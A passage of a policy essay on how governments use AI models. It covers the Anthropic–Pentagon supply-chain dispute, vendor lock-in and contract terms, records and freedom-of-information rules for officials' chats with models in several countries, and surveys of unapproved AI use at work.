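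Henderson's warning seems right, though CCIA, a technology trade group, is hardly neutral, having backed Anthropic in court. Commercial software licences routinely limit what customers may do, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly during negotiations. Legal scholars have also criticised the ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

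On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts. Lin's ruling blocks the president's ban on use by other agencies.

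Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, as it could have done in February by declining to renew Anthropic's contract. The courts disagree about whether it may also label a supplier a security risk for refusing its terms. This affects later negotiations because a firm that can afford to lose one contract may be unable to refuse a term if it expects to lose most of its defence customers as a result.

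### Who lost access

Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Internal State Department instructions were to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, which runs many US sanctions, no longer had the models by the end of the following week. If the trade official had worked there and relied on Claude to criticise her drafts, she would have lost it because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance.

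Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, four weeks after Trump announced it. Her order did not require any agency to resume using Claude, and agencies that had already moved their work elsewhere had little reason to return quickly.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, so it stayed in force at the Pentagon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in July that military contractors had to check whether they were using Claude in their government work, report any such use within three business days and plan how to deal with it. The rule generally did not cover purely commercial use. A consultancy writing a paper for the Pentagon might still have found it simplest to stop its staff from using Claude altogether.

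Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic announced in April that it would deploy Claude Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using it. Amodei met senior White House officials that month to discuss working together. In June, however, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the surviving designation covered its contracts but not NASA's. At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other countries, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defences against them.

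Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the military's classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. The department had given itself 180 days from 5 March, so it was slightly past its 1 September deadline. Moving so much in six months is still impressive. It suggests that large customers are less trapped than they may fear, at least when the defence secretary makes leaving a priority, which is help an ordinary department would not get.

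Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision and offered no test results. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is also weak evidence about which model is better, because the official blamed GenAI.mil itself, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, and adding Claude to the platform would not have solved either problem.

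### Was relying on one model a mistake?

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute. He argued that the lead in AI changes every month or so, and the department might have been stuck with a supplier that fell behind. He is probably right, and the dispute adds a second reason. When Maven and the classified networks use only one company's model, a disagreement over two contract clauses can disrupt everything built on it. With a second model already installed, the department could have let the contract lapse and moved the work at its own pace.

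The Pentagon was slow to apply the lesson on GenAI.mil, where Gemini was the only choice until the end of August. It now has several suppliers, which reduces the risk of missing the best model, but excluding one of the strongest works against that aim.

Using several suppliers would not have solved every problem. If only one model can do a job, as some NSA staff may have felt about Mythos 5, having three others installed helps little. Each extra model also needs testing, approval and staff who know its weaknesses, and departments have too few such staff. For policy advice, two models from different companies are probably enough for most offices. An official can give both the same draft and look closely at where their responses differ.

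Having more suppliers also weakens each supplier's power to refuse. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns partly because he had "many other vendors to choose from". People who worry about unchecked executive power may therefore like this remedy less than Michael does. It protects the government from a company's whims and leaves Congress and the courts to set limits on surveillance and weapons. They are the right bodies to do so if they act in time.

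### How a cheap start becomes expensive

A department can also lose control gradually through low introductory prices. When a supplier charges almost nothing for the first year, as some did under GSA's OneGov deals, staff build their work around the product. The department becomes locked in, and its invoices don't show the cost of that dependence.

Suppose switching suppliers would cost a department $6 million and it plans three years ahead. A rival must then be at least $2 million a year cheaper to justify the switch, so the current supplier can charge up to that much more for an equally good product and keep the customer. In general, the most it can overcharge each year is the cost of switching divided by the number of years in the department's planning period. A supplier can therefore profit from a $1 introductory price if it raises the cost of switching by a few million dollars.

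Slow approval makes this worse, because a department cannot credibly threaten to leave while its only alternative is still waiting for security approval. Annual budgets have a similar effect, because the department has to find the $6 million in one year while the savings arrive over three. The low prices are not necessarily bad for agencies, however. OpenAI kept a discount after its $1 deal ended, and agencies that tested the product for $1 and disliked it lost very little.

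The best time for a department to limit its dependence on a supplier is before signing, while suppliers are still competing. It can set a maximum price for renewals as well as for the first year. It can require the supplier to hand over saved prompts, conversations and settings in a format that other products can read, and to give notice before withdrawing a model. The department should also own the questions it uses to test models, so that it can quickly test a rival's. These terms make it easier to switch suppliers, which limits what the current one can charge later.

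A contract could prepare for disputes over use in the same way. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon leave, and Hegseth wanted up to six months of continued service, so they were close to agreeing on how to separate. If the contract had required a notice period with the service and existing limits unchanged, either side could have ended it without a blacklist. The department would have had to accept the two bans for a few more months, as it had since 2024.

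GSA drafted a standard clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001, in March 2026 and revised it in June. It covers use rights, data ownership, training on government data, foreign components and notice of incidents. A standard clause saves each department from negotiating alone, which especially helps small agencies that would otherwise have little bargaining power against a large AI company. But any mistake in the wording would affect everyone who buys through GSA.

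Use rights are the issue closest to the Anthropic dispute. A right to every lawful use would extend the Pentagon's position to departments that mostly want help with documents, where the argument about commanders under fire does not apply. It could also drive away suppliers that limit how their models are used, leaving officials fewer models to choose from. A narrower right would keep those suppliers but could leave an official unsure whether a question about, say, a chemical weapons programme breaks the terms.

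Data terms probably matter more from day to day to the official planning sanctions. If her department owns what she types and what the model returns, it can take both to another supplier. A ban on training keeps her unpublished plan from shaping a model that a targeted bank's lawyers might later use. Prompt notice of a breach could give her time to change the plan before the bank moves its money. Limits on foreign components reduce the risk of tampering, but they can also rule out suppliers, and each one excluded makes it a little harder for the department to switch.

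## When a conversation with a model must be kept or disclosed

Records law determines whether a department must keep a chat with a model, regardless of who owns the text, and FOI law determines whether a journalist may read it. The two can apply differently to the same chat. For example, a British department may be free to delete an official's chat, but if it still has the chat when an FOI request arrives, it may have to search it.

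### The American test

In guidance sent to agencies on 21 August 2026, the US National Archives mainly concluded that using a model does not by itself create a federal record. Almost any work conversation with a model meets the first half of the legal definition of a record, because an official makes or receives it in public business. Disputes are therefore usually about the second half, which is whether the conversation is worth preserving.

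The memorandum lists six considerations: whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or has some other business or legal reason to keep it. The memorandum doesn't say how many of these are enough or which matters most.

It works through two scenarios. In one, an employee asks a model some early questions for a white paper and leaves the chat history on in case she wants to look back. She then changes topic and never uses the answers, shares them or saves them in an agency system. The questions and answers are probably not records. In the other, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects an employee of misuse, extracts his log and uses it to investigate him. The log becomes a record at that point.

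None of the memorandum's scenarios covers the harder case of an official who reads a model's advice, changes her mind because of it and writes the briefing in her own words. She relied on the advice in a decision, which suggests that the conversation is a record. But she may never have saved or circulated the advice, and most of the memorandum's examples of likely records were saved or circulated.

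The National Archives leaves out logs that only the supplier holds because the agency has not necessarily "received" them. That reason applies only to what the model wrote. The official typed the prompt herself as part of her job, so it fits the memorandum's definition of "made", wherever the text is stored. The agency could still decide that the prompt was not worth preserving, but the supplier's possession of it seems a poor reason to do so.

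In one of the memorandum's examples, an agency may require staff who use AI for FOIA searches to keep their prompts in the case file, because the agency might later have to describe the search to a court.

Under the memorandum, commercial AI software is probably not itself a record, so an agency need not archive a copy of ChatGPT. The memorandum does not exempt what staff do with the software. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported that uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records, which may have led some officials to think the rules are looser than they are.

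### How briefly a record may last

An agency may not have to keep a chat for long, even if it qualifies as a record. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it when it is no longer useful. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it as soon as the later one exists.

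If a model helps produce a report or other finished work, the agency keeps that work for as long as the ordinary schedule for its type requires. The trade official's final briefing on sanctions might therefore be kept for decades, even if the chat that shaped it was lawfully deleted the same afternoon.

### FOIA and the White House

The memorandum interprets only the Federal Records Act. FOIA has a different test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1989. A document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controlled it when the request arrived, whether or not it was worth preserving. A chat that the National Archives would let an official delete could still fall under FOIA if it was still in the agency's ChatGPT workspace when a journalist requested it.

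The agency could argue that a private chat is somewhat like the appointment calendars that officials kept for their own convenience, which the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1984 were not agency records. FOIA also covers records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management, but an AI company that stores chats so users can reread them may not be storing them for that purpose. Even if the requester wins on these points, the exemption for internal deliberations could well cover a chat in which an official asked for policy options. The requester might then learn that the chat exists but be unable to read it.

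The Presidential Records Act of 1978, rather than either of these Acts, governs the president's closest advisers. *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that records the president and his staff create in their official duties belong to the public. The president must ensure that his decisions are adequately documented, and he may destroy records only in narrow circumstances. The Act has no equivalent of the intermediary record that staff can delete once the memo is finished, so in principle a model's rejected advice is better protected in the White House than in the trade official's department.

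The public has to wait much longer for access, though. It begins five years after the president leaves office, and he can restrict some categories of records for up to 12 years. Former and sitting presidents can claim privilege even after that.

The Act's validity is now in dispute. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding, declared the whole Act unconstitutional and said the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The White House then issued its own guidance on records. On 20 May Judge John Bates found that this guidance probably broke the law, partly because it allowed for some work on personal devices without providing for the messages to be preserved. He wrote that the Act does not allow "discretionary deletion or piecemeal preservation", according to Bloomberg Government's *White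 House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

Bates's preliminary injunction binds the White House, the president's and vice president's offices and the chief of staff, but not Donald Trump or JD Vance personally. He relied partly on Congress's constitutional power over federal property. The Congressional Research Service thinks this power may be Congress's strongest source of authority, and the Justice Department's opinion did not address it.

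The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges pressed the administration's lawyer to identify a limit on the president's authority over his work documents. The case could reach the Supreme Court (Johnson, 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). While the appeal is pending, a court order requires White House staff, but not the president, to keep their records.

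Even if the plaintiffs win, staff would probably have no deadline for handing over their chats with a model, though the chats could still be presidential records. Staff who send official texts from a private account must copy them to an official one within 20 days. But the statute applies this rule to systems for communicating "between individuals", and that doesn't seem to cover chats with a model.

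### Britain asks whether the chat still exists

In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information law in most of the UK, published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. It is mainly about members of the public who use chatbots to write requests, but it also covers officials' own chats. If staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the output are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool saves conversations, they are recorded information, and an authority that gets a relevant request must search the tool.

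The British test is simpler than the American one because it does not depend on whether the official relied on the advice, so even answers she ignored are subject to search. An authority cannot withhold an answer just because it contains factual errors, but it can explain them when it releases the text.

However, the guidance is about disclosure and does much less to make officials keep records. It tells authorities to move official content from the AI tool to a corporate records system "with appropriate retention periods", but leaves them to decide how long those periods should be. If a department deletes unused chats after a month, it may have nothing to search when a request arrives later. Once somebody has requested information, erasing it to prevent its release is a crime, but the offence does not cover routine deletion before a request.

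### Peter Kyle's seven questions

One department, DSIT, had already acted largely in line with the ICO's position. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told an interviewer that he often had conversations with ChatGPT. Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist, asked Kyle's department for the full history. He was unsure whether officials would treat it like an email or a search query, since past decisions suggested that some search queries could not be obtained.

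DSIT refused on 11 February, but on grounds of cost. Its reply, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), accepted that the department held some of the material, because Kyle had used ChatGPT partly in his official role. A ChatGPT export contains a readable web page of the chats, a data file and any attachments. The department calculated that converting the data file and separating Kyle's official chats from his personal ones would exceed the limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It volunteered that it could extract his official prompts and the answers from the web page within the limit.

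The department received a request in exactly those terms the same day. DSIT released the chats on 11 March in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), eight weeks after the original request. The obstacle had mostly been the file format, and a less helpful department could have refused without explaining how to get around it.

The release contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum. He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested grants and awareness campaigns. That is policy advice on a subject within his brief, but the release does not show whether he used it. If an American cabinet secretary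 had asked the same question and ignored the answer, the exchange would probably not have been a federal record.

Two later requesters got less, though neither lost much by it. On 19 March somebody asked for the official ChatGPT prompts of every DSIT minister since July 2024. DSIT (2025) technically withheld Kyle's because it had already published them, and added that no other minister in the department had used ChatGPT officially. The department gave a similar answer, in *Copy of an FOI response about Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), to a person who wanted the original correspondence.

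The refusal in DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025) was more substantial. It concerned what staff had written to each other about the story. Stokel-Walker, who made the request, wrote in New Scientist that the department called it vexatious and said sorting the material would take too long. He also reported that many similar requests had failed, as governments relied more on exemptions.

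The Kyle case is therefore a useful but fairly narrow precedent. It established that a department could treat a minister's chats as official information even when they were in an account with an outside company, but it did not test how a department would respond if the chats were sensitive. British law has a qualified exemption for information about the formulation of government policy, under which officials weigh the public interest in disclosure. Officials might well use that exemption to withhold chats about sanctions, though they had little reason to use it for chats about antimatter.

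### Australia asks how much is at stake

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* defines any AI content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record, so the only issue is how long to keep it. Agencies decide this according to risk and value. They can destroy low-value material as a "normal administrative practice", without getting specific permission each time.

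For a routine document, a model's output is usually a minor draft, which the agency can delete along with anything the author left out of the final version. The archives give the example of a Copilot transcript of a low-level meeting, which the agency can delete once the formal minutes are filed. If the document is important, sensitive or part of a decision, the output may count as a major draft or supporting research. The agency should then keep it if it contributed significantly to the final record or helps to explain the decision.

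Agencies can delete most prompts, but when they keep an output as evidence, they may also need to keep the prompt that produced it and link the two. If an agency decides it needs a prompt as evidence but cannot keep it, the archives advise it to consider whether it should use AI for that task at all. This advice is more demanding than anything in the American memorandum.

The weakness is that somebody often has to judge the stakes before anyone knows how the matter will turn out. An Australian official might consider a welfare rule routine and delete the chats behind it a year before a court finds the rule unlawful.

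### What came out in Washington State

Cities in Washington State have released far more chats than Kyle did. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes how reporters from two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett replied most quickly and fully. Most of the chats were mundane, but staff also asked about zoning, gunshot detectors and the questions Everett should consider before adopting tenant protections.

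Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) advised that a model's input and output are public records if they relate to public business. How long a city keeps them depends on their content and function, according to Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024). A city can soon delete records of "transitory" brainstorming, such as using a model as a sounding board, but may have to keep an output that goes into an ordinance for much longer. MRSC, which advises Washington's local governments, noted that a city's duties to a requester depend on whether the record exists on the day the request arrives.

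The logs embarrassed some people. A resident who had complained about an unploughed street learned from them that ChatGPT had written nearly all of the city's reply. The logs also showed that employees often noticed when ChatGPT made things up, such as passenger figures for Bellingham's airport or a state law. Without the logs, the employees' claim to check everything would have been hard to verify.

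Sanford's *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025) reports that records officers had to redact some of the material before releasing it, including details of an open police case, staff performance reviews and computer code that could have exposed the city to hackers. Such redactions add real work to disclosure, although the staff should not have put most of this information into ChatGPT.

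In the most serious case, according to My Bellingham Now's *New details emerge following City of Bellingham's use of AI*, the city opened an independent investigation into allegations that an employee had used ChatGPT to "ensure" that a preferred applicant won a contract. If the allegations are true, the prompt is the most important part of the exchange, because bidding requirements can look neutral to anyone who has not seen the instructions for writing them.

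### Deletion settings and legal holds

The reporters received no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told them that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for her job but had not been logged in, so nothing was saved. She said that she now logs in. She considered the earlier work transitory, and she may have been right about most of it, since she mentioned standard emails and proclamations, but nobody can check this without the chats.

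An official can lose a chat in several ways without deciding to destroy a record. She can use a tool without an account, switch off its history or choose a temporary chat. In products for organisations, an administrator can often set every conversation to expire after a fixed period. The law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt, in *Navigating the Digital Tide*, warned Washington's port authorities that closing a browser tab might amount to unlawful destruction of public records, and suggested they consider requiring staff to log in.

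These settings are a particular problem under the American test. Whether a chat is a federal record depends on what the official later does with it, but a temporary chat may be deleted before she does anything. The National Archives discusses the chat history setting mainly as a convenience for people who want to refresh their memories, and does not tell agencies whether to turn it on.

Personal accounts make the problem worse because the agency cannot control their settings or search their history. The State of Indiana's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* tells officials that work they do through a personal account is still a public record, and that many AI tools have no easy way to retain it. Officials may have to copy the text into an ordinary file themselves, which busy people will often forget to do.

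A legal hold can override both the setting and the retention schedule. When an agency expects a lawsuit or investigation, it must stop deleting material that may be relevant, even if that material is not a federal record. The memorandum does not cover legal holds, so an official who read only the memorandum could delete a chat that her agency's lawyers needed. The ChatGPT prompts in the humanities grants case emerged through discovery.

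For a hold to work, the agency's lawyers have to know which tools staff used and be able to suspend automatic deletion in each before the relevant chats are deleted. Chats that have already been deleted are lost unless the supplier has a copy.

A deleted chat sometimes survives for reasons unconnected with the government. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. For a few months, an official who deleted a work chat from her personal account may have left a better record than a colleague who used the approved Enterprise version. But OpenAI held that record, and neither her department nor someone making a records request could simply look it up.

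### One option used and four ignored

Suppose an adviser asks a model for five ways to respond to a foreign bank that is evading sanctions. She puts the third option in a briefing for her minister and ignores the others. She uses an approved tool that saves her chat history, and no lawsuit is pending.

| Country | The option she used | The four she ignored | Her prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (a department) | Survives in the briefing. The copy in the chat can go once the briefing exists. | Probably not records, so she can delete them at once. | Probably a record if she saved it in an agency system and used it officially, but she can delete it once the briefing exists. |
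| United Kingdom | The department must search for it if somebody asks. | The same, for as long as the tool or another system holds them. | The same. |
| Australia | The department should probably keep it, because sanctions are a sensitive matter. | The department should keep them if they help to explain the decision. | The department may have to keep it as evidence of how the model produced the options. |

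The American answer is less clear-cut than it looks, because a model normally returns all five options in one reply. If she saves the reply to the department's files, she also saves the options she ignored, and the memorandum contains no instruction to split the text. If she copies only the third option, the others stay on the tool. What is kept could therefore depend as much on her working habits as on the law.

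If she sent the whole reply to a colleague, all five options would also be more likely to count as a record, because she would have circulated them. They might still be intermediary records, which the department could delete after finishing the briefing.

In Britain, all five options survive only until somebody deletes them. A journalist who asked for them the next week would probably find that the department still held everything, though it might withhold the material under the policy exemption. A journalist who asked two years later might be told truthfully that the department held only the briefing. The ignored options are most likely to survive in Australia, but only if the adviser recognises that they matter. Even there, she could delete all five if they concerned something minor, such as the layout of a newsletter.

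### Personal notes or a colleague's memo?

The American approach has the practical advantage of giving agencies less to file. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quoted an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the federal government in May 2026. If each had two exchanges a working day, agencies would have nearly seven million to file daily. Storing them would be cheap, but it would be expensive to find the important ones, apply the right records schedule and remove personal information before release. Records offices would probably have to do this with their existing staff. People might also ask more frankly if they knew that their idle questions would not be kept.

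An official who writes five ideas on a pad, crosses out four and shows nobody has not created a federal record. The National Archives applies the same reasoning to a chat that nobody else has seen.

But a chat differs from a notepad when the model produces most of the analysis. If the adviser had asked an economist in her agency for five options, he would probably have emailed them to her. The government would have had good reason to keep that email between two officials as evidence of the advice it received. When a model gives her the same five options, no second official has a copy, so they look like her private notes. The more often officials ask a model instead of emailing a colleague, the more of the advice they receive will be in chats that agencies do not have to keep.

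Investigators often most want to see the advice that was rejected. If the sanctions fail because the bank moves its money through a third country, Congress will ask whether anybody predicted it. One of the four ignored options may have included that prediction. But the briefing would contain only the option she chose, so a reader could reasonably conclude that nobody had foreseen the problem.

If the prompt is lost too, nobody can tell whether the official steered the model towards the answer she wanted. The economist could testify about what he had told her, but investigators can't reliably recreate an exchange with a model, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model and the same model can answer differently the second time.

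Defenders of the memorandum can answer that the Federal Records Act still requires agencies to document their policies and decisions adequately, even if the chats are not kept. If the adviser rejected four serious options, the file should explain why. That is a good answer, but it is weaker where officials do not write such explanations, because the same adviser decides whether she relied on the model, whether to save the exchange and what to put in the briefing. Software that captured chats automatically would remove some of that discretion, but it would also keep a lot of worthless material.

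The memorandum's approach is reasonable for the many chats about wording and background, but it is much harder to defend when an official asks a model what the government should do. The Australian rule is better in those cases because it depends on how important the decision is as well as on whether anyone used or shared the text. The rule would still fail if the tool deleted the chat before the adviser realised she needed it.

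## Whether the rules make officials hold back or use unapproved tools

Officials may hold back questions or turn to unapproved tools, and the two problems have different causes. An official with a good approved model may avoid asking what she wants to know because a journalist might read the question, which leaves the department with no record to keep or disclose. If the approved tool is missing, weak or watched by her managers, she may use a private account that the department can neither secure nor search. Looser disclosure rules might help with the first problem, but they would do little for an official who wants a better tool.

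### Did FOI make advice less frank?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the prospect of disclosure changes what officials ask an AI model. The closest evidence concerns memos and minutes, and much of it is British. Politicians have long complained that freedom of information law has a "chilling effect" on candour. Robert Hazell of University College London's Constitution Unit separated this complaint into three claims: officials give less thorough advice, ministers talk less frankly, and the written record gets worse.

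Professor Hazell's unit interviewed 100 people for a study of Whitehall and 20 more for a project on policymaking. According to the Independent Freedom of Information Commission's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015), ministers strongly believed that freedom of information (FOI) had a chilling effect, while officials were more balanced and recognised that a request for any one piece of advice was unlikely. Hazell had found no strong evidence that FOI directly caused a chill. Where records had got worse, he thought tighter resources and the move to electronic files were also to blame.

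The unit concluded that FOI had not harmed the quality of advice, but that the written record was sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*. Some candid advice was apparently given in conversation and not written down.

Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, reports that officials expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one, and that departments' use of the two exemptions that protect decision-making had not jumped. The second finding is weak evidence, because officials who had stopped writing sensitive things down would have had less to exempt. Interviews are also limited evidence, because ministers who dislike FOI have a reason to exaggerate its effects, civil servants may be reluctant to admit that they water down advice, and neither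 group can show how the advice would have read without the Act. There is at least one clear case of avoidance, in Northern Ireland, where an inquiry into a renewable heating scandal found that people had kept no records of meetings in order to frustrate FOI requests.

The actual risk of disclosure was small. Between 2005 and 2015 British central government received more than 400,000 requests and used the exemption for policymaking and ministerial communications in about 8,000 of them. Requesters took 213 of those refusals to the Information Commissioner, who ruled wholly or partly against the department in 90. By 2015 he was fully upholding 24 of 29 refusals.

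The Independent Freedom of Information Commission, which published these figures in its 2016 report, did not think they settled the matter, because officials cannot know in advance which advice somebody will request. Officials can still guess that a sanctions plan is much more likely to attract a request than a note on office leases, so a low average risk may be little comfort to those with the most sensitive questions. The commission wanted the law to make clear that protection for advice does not weaken merely because the government has made its decision. It also wanted to keep the public interest test, under which even sensitive advice can be released.

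### Why a chatbot might be different

The British findings may be too reassuring when applied to chatbots. An official who thought a point too delicate for a memo could make it to the minister in person, so the minister still got frank advice that the written record left out. A model can answer only what a user types or dictates, and the tool may save every word, so a user who won't put a question on record can't get the model's advice on it.

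People also ask models things they would never put in a memo, as Peter Kyle did when he asked ChatGPT to explain antimatter. An official who fears looking ignorant might stop asking basic questions, which can be the most useful ones. Worthy describes a professional habit of worrying more about a missing record than an awkward one. That habit may not extend to chats, because few people expect to find a chat on file as they would a formal memo.

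Private messages are probably a better comparison for chatbot use than memos. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's former first minister, agreed that people used language on WhatsApp that they would not have used elsewhere, according to Political Quarterly. Those messages could be disclosed under FOI law, but people wrote them anyway, and some deleted them later. Vaughan Gething, a Welsh minister, told a group chat that he was deleting its messages because "they can be captured in an FOI". In that case, the prospect of disclosure affected what he kept more than what he had written. If officials treat chatbots the same way, they will keep asking frank questions and delete the history afterwards, which would harm accountability more than the advice.

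A department could test fairly cheaply whether the prospect of disclosure makes staff hold back. It could give staff the same approved model and policy problem, tell a randomly chosen half that their chats might be released, and have graders compare the two groups' questions and finished advice without knowing which group was told. Logs that cities have already released, like those in Washington State, can't show this because they leave out whatever people decided not to ask.

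### How many officials use unapproved tools?

Survey estimates of secret AI use vary widely, partly because the surveys measure different things. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reported that almost one in ten British workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a technology vendor's survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Both surveys covered workers in general, so neither is a good guide to public servants.

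The most direct figure for government comes from Thomson Reuters. In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) reports that about 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in all industries. She gives no sample size, and her company sells AI tools to professionals. "Not sanctioned" could include tools that nobody had ruled on. Butler blames slow procurement and approval but gives no survey data on people's reasons.

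Comparing the two figures still gives mild evidence that records and FOI laws are not the main reason people use private accounts. Those laws apply to government far more than to private firms, so if they were the main reason, unapproved use should be higher in government, but it was lower. The evidence is only mild because public servants may be more cautious than other workers, or less willing to admit to breaking a rule.

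Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) draws on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Among AI enthusiasts in workplaces with poor access to tools, 64% used personal logins for work and 70% used AI without their manager knowing. These figures don't represent public servants in general. The comparison between workplaces is also partly circular, because Public First scored access partly by whether workers used workplace systems rather than personal ones, so the use of personal accounts would tend to lower a workplace's score. Poor access put some people off using AI at work. In poorly equipped organisations, a third of those who used AI in their private lives never used it at work.

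Two other surveys don't show whether staff used unapproved tools. In Canada, KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI in their jobs relied on publicly available tools, but an employer may allow its staff to use these. In a New Zealand union's survey of 900 members, reported by the NZ Herald, 94% described their use of AI as self-initiated rather than required by their work process, which doesn't show whether it was permitted. The more worrying result was that 58% had not been told what they must not upload, and people who don't know a rule can't be evading it.

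Self-reports may also miss much of the unapproved use. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that AI is now built into everyday software such as grammar checkers, so workers may use an unapproved model without realising it. The Dutch city of Eindhoven has better evidence because it checked its own outgoing internet traffic. It found that staff had sent personal data about residents and employees to public AI sites, including documents from youth care cases. Illingworth, in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, citing Dutch broadcasters, writes that staff uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. The city banned public AI sites in October 2025, on the day it reported the breach to the regulator. A check of office network traffic would still miss an official using her own laptop at home.

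The surveys provide less evidence about motives, but one motive is unrelated to records law. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026), an article on the same Deloitte research, reports that many workers hide their AI use because they worry managers will conclude that AI can do their jobs. Those workers might prefer no tool at all to an approved one that shows managers every prompt, and a new FOI exemption would not change that.

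### Twenty minutes at home

A defence official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription matched four hours on government systems. That is a twelvefold difference, much larger than any measured in the government trials of AI assistants.

This official had access to an approved platform with several leading models and still found it far less productive than a private subscription, so approving a model does not always remove the motive to use unapproved tools. This is a single anecdote, so it does not show how common the experience is, and nobody timed the work or compared the results. The official also did not say whether the work at home was government work or involved government data, so it may not have been unapproved use.

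The official's reasons, which are more informative than the numbers, were about features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as agents and a way for other software to call its models, rather than disclosure or the access lag. Security rules may well explain why some of those features were missing. If so, providing a better tool would partly mean changing the rules. The limits may also have varied between users, since the platform's task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July.

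Another official at the same conference used the approved tools for "anything I can" and required staff to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Both officials are anonymous and their accounts differ, so neither is a sound basis for policy.

### The precedent of private messaging

Governments have already faced a similar problem with WhatsApp. *Behind the screens* (2022), a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, examined Britain's health department after complaints that ministers had conducted pandemic business through private accounts. The investigators found that ministers and staff had used private channels extensively, with poor security controls. This was not in itself unlawful, and ministers regularly copied information to government accounts. But the use was so extensive that the commissioner saw a risk that people had failed to preserve parts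 of the record. The department replied that private channels had brought operational benefits at a time of exceptional pressure.

The Covid inquiry exposed larger gaps. Its lead counsel said that Scottish politicians and staff had apparently deleted most of their messages, according to Computing's *Scottish Government to stop using WhatsApp in spring 2025*. Arlene Foster, Northern Ireland's former first minister, told the inquiry that she had regularly deleted all her WhatsApp messages for security reasons, not to conceal anything. She added that the inquiry might be able to get some of them from the people she had written to. Deleted exchanges with a chatbot could not be recovered this way, because no other person took part in them.

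Bans have had mixed results. In 2020, Wales barred staff from using WhatsApp for government business. Martins recounts in *Mobile messaging apps and non-corporate technology use* that the top Welsh civil servant, who was responsible for the policy, later testified that she had not known ministers had the app on their official phones. England's 2023 rules bar messaging apps only for information above the lowest security classification. Scotland went further after Martins's review and removed the apps from government devices in 2025. The Scottish Government's *Mobile messaging apps removed from government devices* explains that the ban covers ministers, advisers and contractors, and that a few emergency teams had until the end of that year to comply. The ban does not cover personal phones.

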